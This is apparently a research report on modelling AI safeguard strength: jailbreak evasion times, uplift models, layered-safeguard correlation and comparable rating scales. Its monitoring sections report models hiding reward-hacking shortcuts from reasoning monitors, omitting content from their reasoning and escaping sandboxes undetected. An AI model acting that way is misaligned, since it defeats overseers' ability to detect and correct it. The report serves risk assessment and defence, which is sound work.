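In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a fixed amount of time to their total for each ban. To find that amount, a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate how much difference those would make. The developer needs to run this second test only once for a given set of identity checks, and published studies may already include this measurement.

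Suppose a tester spends seven hours getting the answers and would have been banned three times in the process. If a new account takes 12 hours to obtain, the total time needed to evade the safeguards is 7 + 3 × 12, or 43 hours. If it takes one hour, the total is ten hours. The total therefore depends on both how many bans the monitor causes and how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

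The 43 hours apply only to monitored accounts. On an unmonitored account nobody issues the bans, so an attack still takes seven hours. It is safer to keep the two groups separate until the modeller converts hours into risk with an uplift model. An attacker willing to spend 20 hours would give up on a monitored account and succeed on an unmonitored one, but a modeller who averaged the two figures using 90% coverage would get 39.4 hours and wrongly conclude that this attacker always fails.

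Clymer and colleagues also adjust their test for patching, in which the developer retrains its models every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in the test before the next update, while a real attacker would benefit from only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore updates the models after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Without this change, the test would underestimate how much patching helps.

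### Monitoring what the AI itself does

Companies also monitor AI agents for misconduct that no user asked for, as in Anthropic's four incidents. The same four measurements apply, but the use is often internal, and outsiders can seldom check it. One exception is *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, for which Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks at OpenAI with access to its code and its monitors' instructions. They estimated the share of agent activity that OpenAI monitored and found several new weaknesses in the system. Their work covers the system as of July 21, 2026, when OpenAI was already changing it, so their coverage estimate may have been out of date by the time they published in October.

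Outside reviewers usually have less evidence to work with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

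METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A modeller working only from published documents would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

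The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misconduct. Mowshowitz replies that the company failed to notice more than 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures should raise coverage, though "most" is too vague to use in the calculation above.

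### When the AI becomes harder to monitor

Monitoring more activity helps only if that activity gives the monitor something to detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends partly on the AI, so detection can get worse when a company releases a new model, even if the monitor stays the same.

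Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before acting. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text offers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also say that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour, and that developers' training decisions could remove the opportunity.

Google described an example in October 2026. During one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied only on these mentions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts before the change and 64% after it. Someone who counted only the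 alerts would have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved by more than half. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties that monitors depend on and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported some of the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested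 this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models would leave content out in ordinary use.

In another AISI experiment, the monitor had access only to the agent's actions, not its reasoning. The researchers asked models to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer one that AISI did not identify. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it corresponds to about 16% of all runs.

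The 45% figure depends on how often models escape as well as how often the monitor misses an escape, so it should not be used as the monitor's miss rate. Part of the increase may come from models that are better at escaping, with no change in how well the monitor detects them. Suppose an older model escapes in 20% of its attempts and a newer one in 60%, and the monitor misses half of the escapes in both cases. The share of attempts that end in an unseen escape would triple from 10% to 30%. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. To estimate a detection rate, a modeller would need to know how many escapes succeeded in each sandbox and how many of those raised an alarm.

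## Converting the measurements into a change in expected loss

A safeguard may take seven hours to break and detect 87% of attempts, but neither figure measures how much harm it prevents. Seven hours may deter someone acting on impulse, but it matters little to someone who has set aside a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that test results can guide decisions about releasing a model only if developers connect them to levels of risk. Clymer and colleagues do this with an uplift model that compares the time needed to evade safeguards with the time attackers are willing to spend.

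### The uplift model

The model starts with three estimates from experts on the threat: the number of attempts per year (*a*), the expected damage from each success (*D*), and how long attackers keep trying before they stop. That time varies by attacker, so it is a distribution, *f*(*t*), showing how common attempts of *t* days are.

The modeller then needs a curve, *p*(*t*), that gives the chance that an attempt of *t* days succeeds. There are three versions of it: *p*₀ for attackers without the AI model, *p*ᵤ for attackers with the unsafeguarded model, and *p*ₛ for attackers with the safeguarded one. Experts estimate the first, and tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate the second. In each case the expected annual harm is

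*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Suppose half of them stop after 20 days, with a 2% chance of success, and half stop after 100 days, with a 10% chance, so the average is 6%. With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $60 million a year.

To get the third curve, Clymer and colleagues shift the second one. An attacker with the unsafeguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Testers measure *E*(*r*), the total time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* requests answered. The attacker makes the same progress as before but later:

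*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

For example, an attacker who makes ten requests a day has 100 answers after ten days. If safeguards add five days to the time needed to get those answers, the attacker's chance of success on day 15 is what it would have been on day ten without them. Attackers are no more patient than before, so more of them stop before they have made much progress.

The uplift from the safeguarded model is *R*ₛ − *R*₀, its expected harm minus the expected harm without it. The paper's formula for *R*₀ (equation 2) mistakenly uses the curve for the unsafeguarded model. The text calls for the curve without AI, which the paper defines just above. With the equation as printed, an unsafeguarded model would appear to have no uplift, and a safeguarded one would appear to make the world safer than having no model at all.

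### Defining the modifier

Clymer and colleagues stop at uplift in absolute terms, such as deaths or dollars a year. Dividing the uplift with safeguards by the uplift without them gives a modifier:

*M* = (*R*ₛ − *R*₀) / (*R*ᵤ − *R*₀)

A modifier *M* of 1 means the safeguards give no protection, and 0 means they remove all the harm that the model would add. The expected loss is *R*₀ + *M* × (*R*ᵤ − *R*₀), where *R*₀ is the expected loss without the model and *R*ᵤ is the expected loss with the model but no safeguards. The modifier therefore never reduces the harm that attackers could do without the model.

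If safeguards change neither the number of attempts nor the damage per success, *a* and *D* cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the three average chances of success. This helps because *a* and *D* are especially hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of a risk model. The experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities.

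Forecasts can also imply a modifier without any test of the safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity of the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% with a package of countermeasures. That implies a modifier of (0.4 − 0.3) / (1.25 − 0.3), or about 0.11. The package included closed model weights and protection against jailbreaks, but also a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the AI safeguards alone would probably have a modifier well above 0.11.

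### A worked example

Exponential curves make the model easy to solve by hand. In this example, which uses invented numbers, attackers keep trying for 60 days on average, and the share still trying after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). The chance of success by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where the time scale *τ* is larger when progress is slower. *τ* is 600 days with the unsafeguarded model and 6,000 days without AI.

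At any moment an attacker may succeed, at a rate of 1/*τ* per day, or give up, at a rate of 1/60 per day. The chance that success comes first is

(1/*τ*) / (1/*τ* + 1/60) = 60 / (60 + *τ*)

With the unsafeguarded model this is 60/660, or 9.1%. Without AI it is 60/6,060, or 1.0%.

Now suppose that evading the safeguards doubles the time every step takes. The time scale rises from 600 to 1,200 days and the chance of success falls to 60/1,260, or 4.76%. The modifier is

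(4.76 − 0.99) / (9.09 − 0.99) = 0.47

Suppose instead that the attacker spends one day finding a universal jailbreak and then uses the model freely. After that day, e^(−1/60), or 98.3%, of attackers are still trying. An exponential distribution has no memory, so those who remain will invest another 60 days on average and have the usual 9.09% chance. The overall chance is 0.983 × 9.09%, or 8.94%, and the modifier is

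(8.94 − 0.99) / (9.09 − 0.99) = 0.98

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the results are:

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected annual harm | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded model | 9.1% | $90.9 million | 1 |
| One-day jailbreak | 8.9% | $89.4 million | 0.98 |
| Every step takes twice as long | 4.8% | $47.6 million | 0.47 |
| No AI | 1.0% | $9.9 million | 0 |

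The formula can also give a negative modifier. If evasion made every step take 20 times as long, the chance of success would be 0.5%, lower than without AI, because the safeguarded curve is calculated as if attackers keep using the model however slow it becomes. Real attackers would stop using it, so the modeller should take the higher of the safeguarded curve and the curve without AI at each point. This keeps the modifier at zero or above.

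### Costs that attackers pay once

Requiring a one-day jailbreak lowers the modifier so little because the attacker compares that day with a 60-day project. That comparison doesn't depend on how much harder the safeguard is to break than last year's. Davies presented the UK institute's times for breaking biological safeguards, which rose from ten minutes to seven hours between two models. If a project day has eight working hours and the attacker spends that time only once per model, the modifier falls from 0.9996 to 0.984, so a 42-fold increase in the time needed prevents less than 2% of the harm that the model adds.

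The result is very different if the attacker has to pay the seven hours repeatedly:

| When the attacker spends seven hours | Slowdown of the project | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Once | None after the first day | 0.98 |
| For every five days of project work | 1.175 times | 0.85 |
| For every day of project work | 1.875 times | 0.50 |

A one-off delay would have to reach about 39 working days to match a safeguard that doubles the time every step takes. Few published tests have run long enough to show a delay that long. Testers with enough skill may need only days to jailbreak even a well-defended model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A one-off delay of five days would give a modifier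 of 0.91.

Whether the effort of jailbreaking is one-off depends mostly on what the provider does after the first success. The attacker has to repeat the effort if the provider patches the jailbreak or bans the account, but not if the jailbreak keeps working. If a tester records only the time to the first universal jailbreak, a modeller can't tell which row of the table applies. The modeller can tell from the full *E*(*r*) curve, because it flattens after the first success if the effort is one-off and keeps climbing if the attacker has to repeat it.

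Attackers also differ in how long they need to get past the safeguards. The institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts. If a novice took 20 times as long, the seven hours would become 17.5 working days and the modifier would be 0.72. But a novice who copies a published jailbreak needs almost no time. As with monitored and unmonitored accounts, the modeller should average the resulting chances of success, not the times. If half of attackers can copy a jailbreak and half need 60 days to find one, the modifier is 0.65, while using the average time of 30 days would give 0.56.

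### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
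4. The AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unsafeguarded model.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The exponential example breaks the first assumption because it gives attackers a small chance of success in the first two weeks. This hardly affects the result, since the 20% of attackers who stop by then account for under 3% of successes. The assumption could become a problem if a more capable model shortened a project from several months to a few days.

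The second and fourth assumptions are the most doubtful. In Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and none of the four accounted for most of the uplift overall. If safeguards affect any of these besides the chance of success, *a* and *D* no longer cancel. Suppose the unsafeguarded model in the example also raised the number of attempts from ten to 20 a year. A safeguard that doubles the time every step takes would have a modifier of 0.50 if all 20 attempts continued, and 0.22 if it also deterred the extra ten. The modeller can't choose between those figures without evidence about whether the safeguard deters attempts.

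The fourth assumption also covers what happens after AI makes attackers better at a task. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a large outbreak caused by people would only double. A 400% increase in laboratory success would therefore increase the risk by 100%, or a quarter as much. If the same ratio held for smaller uplifts, the factor of a quarter would cancel and leave the modifier unchanged, but one forecast about one size of uplift can't establish that the ratio is constant.

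The third assumption has little effect on the average. Ten attempts a year with a 5% chance each give an average of half a success a year, whether or not they are independent. But if all ten attackers depend on the same jailbreak, they may succeed or fail together, and then there is a 5% chance of ten successes in one year. An insurer would need much more capital in that case than if the attempts were independent, although the modifier is the same.

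The fifth assumption fails when attackers switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so public safety depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards within reach. Suppose two models are equally helpful, but one has a modifier of 0.1 and the other takes a day to break. Attackers who know this will use the second model, so society's modifier will be about 0.98. The first developer's figure is accurate for its own model but understates the overall risk.

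Other models also affect the baseline. If *R*₀ describes a world without one particular model, it includes attacks that use competing models. Suppose these shorten the time scale without the model from 6,000 days to 700. The chance of success is then 7.9% without the model and 9.1% with its unsafeguarded version, so the model adds little. A safeguard that doubles the time every step takes now has a modifier of zero, even though it is no stronger than before, because attackers do better with competing models. Anthropic gives a similar example about Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model could have given attackers a serious advantage by finding the flaw before any other tool could, but finding it today gives them no advantage because every scanner detects it. Modellers should therefore report the uplift without safeguards next to the modifier, so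 that readers can tell whether a safeguard is strong or the model just isn't worth jailbreaking.

The sixth assumption, the number of answers attackers need per day, helps determine whether they have to overcome a safeguard once or repeatedly. If they need only a few answers a day, a provider that patches its model every night can force them to find a new jailbreak each day. But the patch comes too late if an AI agent can collect every answer the project needs in one afternoon. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the daily number to the most that any stage of the project would require.

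The result is a toy model with very uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions prevent it from underestimating risk, but too many would lead to false alarms and needless restrictions. An insurer also has reason to limit them because a price based on the worst case for every input would be far above the expected loss.

### Combining several layers

A modeller who has a separate test result for each of a provider's safeguards can multiply the pass rates only if the layers fail independently. If 5% of harmful requests pass one layer and 10% pass another, multiplication implies that 0.5% pass both. But if every request that passes the stricter layer also passes the other, 5% pass both, and the less strict layer adds no protection.

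Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, the share that passes both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

For the 5% and 10% layers, a correlation of 0.2 raises the share that passes both from 0.5% to 1.8%. The share reaches its maximum of 5% at a correlation of 0.69, the highest possible for two layers with these pass rates.

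The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one of ten billion cases if they were independent. If they all share a weakness that an attacker can exploit 1% of the time, the true figure is at least one in 100.

Measurements suggest that dependence varies with how the layers work. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should block. One layer was 174 fixed rules that match text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

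| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the second judge caught only about half of what the first one missed. Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. At that correlation, 3.3% of requests would pass both a layer that misses 5% and one that misses 10%, more than six times the 0.5% expected if the layers failed independently.

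A better score for one layer may not improve the whole system. Yang added rules about cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past three judges. The judges may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any system to recognise. Yang could not separate the two explanations, because difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how Yang measured it. Nobody in the test was trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched, so the rules and judges might not remain nearly independent in a real attack.

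Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers who adapted to the safeguards, though on small, older open-weight models. Their attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguards, 65% with the best single safeguard, and 57% with all six working together. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted 14%, which is too low partly because that calculation counts the model's own resistance six times. A more careful estimate, which counted only the requests that had got past every safeguard in separate tests, was still too low at 47%. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

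A seventh safeguard, a separate classifier, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% on its own. Adding the other six did not measurably change that rate, but it raised refusals on a set of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. A second type of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier 19% of the time. The classifier's pass rate and its correlation with other layers therefore both depend on the attacker.

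Dependence between the layers can change the modifier a great deal. In the exponential example, suppose an attacker needs five answers a day, each try takes two minutes, and every try has the same chance of passing both layers. If that chance is 0.5%, an answer takes 200 tries on average, and five answers take about 33 hours. Each project day then requires more than four extra working days, and the modifier is 0.11. If the chance is 5%, five answers take just over three hours, and the modifier is 0.69. Both estimates are based on the same test results for each layer and differ only in the assumed dependence.

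The safest solution is to test the layers together, as Clymer and colleagues do for every safeguard except bans. The testers' evasion time then reflects any weakness that the layers share.

### Separate modifiers for attackers and domains

A single modifier for a model would depend on an assumed mix of attackers, much as a single credit for roof nails depends on an assumed mix of storms. The table shows how the same one-off delay of seven days affects three invented groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, it omits the two-week minimum and uses the same success curves as before for every group.

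| Attackers | Average time invested | Success added by the unsafeguarded model | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 10 days | 1.5 percentage points | 0.44 |
| Committed individuals | 60 days | 8.1 percentage points | 0.88 |
| Funded groups | 365 days | 32.1 percentage points | 0.98 |

The safeguard prevents more than half of the added harm from hobbyists and almost none from funded groups. The real gap would probably be wider, because funded groups can hire people who break safeguards faster.

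To combine the groups, the modeller should weight each modifier by the harm that the unsafeguarded model would add. Suppose there are 100 hobbyists and ten funded groups, and every success does the same damage. The overall modifier is then 0.81, because the ten groups account for more than two-thirds of the added successes. Weighting by the number of attackers would wrongly give 0.49. If the funded groups' successes also do more damage, the overall modifier is closer to 0.98.

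Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, so a modeller can't measure the modifier for one group and scale it for another. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the AI available at the time added no risk. The modifier is undefined for those scenarios because the formula would divide by zero, so the modeller should record that there was no uplift.

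Each domain needs its own modifier, partly because evading safeguards takes more effort in some domains than in others, by a factor of 30 on one model that the UK institute tested. AI also speeds up some kinds of attack more than others, so two domains with identical safeguard test results can have quite different modifiers. In the example, the unsafeguarded model makes the attacker ten times as fast, and a safeguard that doubles the time every step takes has a modifier of 0.47. If the model made the attacker five times as fast, the same safeguard would have a modifier of 0.39. If the model only doubled the attacker's speed, the safeguard would cancel the whole advantage and the modifier would be zero.

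### When a safeguard suddenly fails

All these modifiers describe a stable situation, but a safeguard can lose most of its strength on the day someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case with attempts that begin at random times and safeguards that stop working for everyone at a chosen moment. They run the simulation many times and record how the annual rate of expected harm changes.

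The simulation has to handle attackers who are partway through a project when a jailbreak appears. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success at that moment, the program finds the point at which someone with the unsafeguarded model would have had the same chance, and the attacker continues along that model's faster curve from there. This relies on three assumptions: the jailbroken model is as useful as the unsafeguarded one, an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the model available, and the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts or change their timing. The last assumption seems the weakest, since a widely reported jailbreak would probably encourage people to try.

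In the paper's example, risk starts rising quickly after the jailbreak and eventually levels off. It crosses the developer's threshold after three months, so the one-month response rule leaves the developer time to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model. The printed pseudo-code appears to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk and understate the delay. Anyone who reuses the code should correct this first.

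The delay exists because projects take time. In the exponential example, suppose safeguards make every step take five times as long, which gives a modifier of 0.12, and then fail completely. The modifier rises gradually toward 1, because most of the attackers who finish in the next few weeks made much of their progress while the safeguards worked. It reaches 0.49 after 30 days and 0.80 after 81 days. If attackers spent five days on average instead of 60, it would reach 0.80 in about a week, and a one-month response would be far too slow. The three-month figure therefore applies only to the paper's example.

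A developer can restrict access in much less than one month if it has to. According to CNAS, US officials received reports of a jailbreak within days of Claude Fable 5's public release in June 2026. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had to disable the model abruptly for all customers to comply. Anthropic later restored access.

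The case is weaker evidence that a developer would act so quickly on its own judgement. CNAS reports that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak, and that it disabled access when the government intervened. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and not universal, and still disagreed with the government about its severity in late June. The one-month period starts when the developer recognises that risk is rising, so a dispute like this could use up much of the three months before that period begins.

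## Scoring safeguards on a common scale

Buyers, regulators and insurers want to compare different models' safeguards, but published scores can give opposite impressions. F5, a security company, measures how vulnerable a model is to common jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input). On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scores 93.31 and ranks third, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and in its July 2026 test of four models, an earlier version, Grok 4.5, was the cheapest to break. Grok's safeguards may have improved between the two versions, or F5's attacks may be easier to resist, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone.

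### What has to match

A difference between two scores reflects the safeguards only if the testers used the same attacker, budget, domain, success threshold and access route, at about the same time.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings, and found that more capable models made better attackers. If a lab upgrades its attacking model between two tests, the second target will look weaker even if its safeguards are just as good. Human testers also differ in ability. Of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's competition figures, only 1,179 broke any model.

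A longer search finds more jailbreaks. One European standard for security products deals with this by fixing the evaluation time in advance. It defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so a laboratory can plan the test, according to iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). Safeguard strength can depend more on the domain than on the model, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

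Timm and colleagues report that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak falls as the success threshold rises from 60% to 90%, even though jailbreaks that meet a stricter threshold should be rarer. Their hypothetical attacker has to confirm statistically that each promising jailbreak meets the threshold. By their formula, this takes 142 requests at 60% and only 25 at 90%, and the saving outweighs the extra searching. A modeller therefore can't rely on guesswork to adjust a score for a threshold other than FAR.AI's 75%.

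The access route includes the model's settings. FAR.AI sent every attack through the providers' programming interfaces, but in the first stage it ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference worked against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They still did best, so the ranking holds. If the difference had favored them, the comparison would have been much less informative.

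Scores also go out of date. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public databases for a product's vulnerabilities if 30 days or more pass before they finish their report. A jailbreak can also spread within a month, so a modeller comparing a test from January with one from June should check what became public in between.

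### Rankings and scales

A ranking of models gives only their order. The gap between first and second place may be tiny while the gap between second and third is huge, so averaging ranks or using them in a loss calculation makes no sense. A loss model needs a ratio scale, on which twice the score means twice the quantity.

Dollars measure the cost of an attack on a ratio scale, but protection is not proportional to that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 would-be attackers would spend $100 to break a safeguard, 90 would spend $200, 30 would spend $5,000 and 10 would spend $10,000. Doubling the cost from $100 to $200 stops five of them, while doubling it from $5,000 to $10,000 stops 20, four times as many.

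The modifier from the uplift model measures harm on a ratio scale, so a modifier of 0.4 leaves twice as much of the added harm as a modifier of 0.2. But its value depends on who the attackers are, so a safeguard can't be given one permanent score. A common scale should record the measurements used to calculate the modifier, and each modeller should add their own assumptions about the attackers.

### How insurers grade communities

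Property insurers have graded whole communities for more than a century. The Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule grades a community's building code and how well officials enforce it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to Verisk, developed it after Hurricane Andrew. ISO's *What? Why? When? And What Do I Do?* cites experts' estimates that Andrew's losses would have been 30–40% lower if Florida communities had strictly enforced their existing codes.

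ISO collects 1,243 data points on code administration, reviews of building plans and on-site inspections, according to its *Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)*. It uses these to calculate two scores between 0 and 100, one for houses and one for commercial buildings, and converts each score into a class from 1 (best) to 10.

The classes are rankings, and they have unequal widths. MTAS's *How Does the BCEGS Work?*, a guide for Tennessee cities, lists class 1 as 93 to 100 points and class 9 as 10 to just under 25. A town could therefore more than double its score, from 11 to 24, without leaving class 9. Classes 1–3 earn the largest insurance credits, classes 4–9 earn smaller ones and class 10 earns none.

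A credit applies only to buildings constructed in the year ISO classified the community or later, since stricter inspections today don't make a house built in 1985 safer. The same rule would suit AI, because a grade for a provider's newest model shouldn't lower the price for a customer who still uses an older one. ISO tries to re-evaluate each city every five years, a schedule that would suit AI less well.

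The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which Trout and colleagues trace to a schedule from 1915, grades how well a community can fight fires. It gives a community between 0 and 105.5 points for its emergency communications, its fire department's equipment and training, and its water supply. Insurers charge less where the rating is better. ISO's graders score the community's resources and procedures, reasonably assuming that a well-equipped fire department puts out fires faster.

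### How testers rate safes and security products

*Safe Burglary Ratings Explained* describes two ways of rating safes, by how they are built and by attacking them. Insurers' B and C classes depend only on the thickness of the steel, so a C-class safe needs a door at least an inch thick and a body at least half an inch thick. Underwriters Laboratories instead rates safes by having people try to break into them.

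A TL-30 safe has resisted attack with tools for 30 minutes, which the retailer Safe & Vault Store says is net working time. According to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack the safe, and for TL-30 they may use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, which the 15-minute test does not allow. The testers study the blueprints first. Safe & Vault Store says that for the six-sided rating, entry means opening the door or cutting a hole of six square inches. Each rating therefore specifies how many people attack, what tools, knowledge and time they have, and what counts as success.

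The ratings also specify which surfaces the testers attacked. In UL (2009), TL-30 covers only the door and front face, and TL-30X6 covers the whole body. To earn TL-30X6, a safe has to resist attack for 30 minutes on each side, so a thick door can't make up for a thin back.

The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of computer products, allows for more kinds of attacker. Evaluators using its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) estimate an attack's "attack potential", a points score for the resources it takes. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment, and window of opportunity (how long the attacker can get at the target). A higher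 score means fewer people could carry out the attack.

The evaluator tests only up to the level that the certificate requires. The Swedish certification body says evaluators need not determine whether a more capable attacker could exploit any weaknesses. As with a TL-30 safe's rating, the result is a lower bound on strength.

The weakness of attack potential is that it adds different factors into a single score. Suppose, using made-up values, that an attack scores one point for each full week of work, five if it requires an expert, and ten if it requires confidential documents. A novice's 15-week attack scores 15, and so does an expert's two-day attack that uses leaked confidential documents. A safeguard that falls to the first attack would get the same rating as one that falls to the second, although the two safeguards keep out very different people.

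### Which scale transfers best

Attack potential transfers best to AI, because AI testers already record most of its factors:

| Factor | What to record for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Working hours and calendar days to a universal jailbreak |
| Expertise | Whether the tester was a novice or a professional |
| Knowledge | Whether the tester could read the model's private reasoning or the provider's safeguard policies |
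| Access | An ordinary account, or a prototype with some protections removed |
| Equipment | Attack software and computing time |
| Window of opportunity | Time until the provider bans the account or blocks the jailbreak |

The factors should be kept separate rather than added into a total. A modeller who knows that an attack took an expert seven hours with inside information can ask how many real attackers have that expertise and information, whereas a total of 15 points doesn't show what the attack required.

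The burglary rating of a safe is mostly the number of minutes it resists attack, which works because opening one safe doesn't open the next. A jailbreak is easy to copy, so an AI scale needs separate ratings for how hard it is to find a jailbreak and how hard it is to use a published one. Like the safe standard, the scale should define exactly what counts as a break-in and require protection on every side.

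ISO's building-code schedule is the better guide for monitoring because it scores enforcement as well as the written code. A grader who read only Anthropic's policy on bioweapon filters would have missed the eleven months when the filters were off for contractors' chats.

### FAR.AI's bands and Minimal Standard

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a common scale is needed because labs have usually compared each model with its own predecessor. This can show improvement, but not whether the model is secure by a common standard or safer than a competitor's. FAR.AI sorts its cost estimates into weak (under $500), moderate ($500 to $5,000) and strong (over $5,000) bands.

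The band depends on whether the attacker screens each jailbreak before testing it in full:

| Model | Domain | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Chemical | $102, weak | $719, moderate |
| | Cyber | $206, weak | $954, moderate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical | $307, weak | $3,300, moderate |
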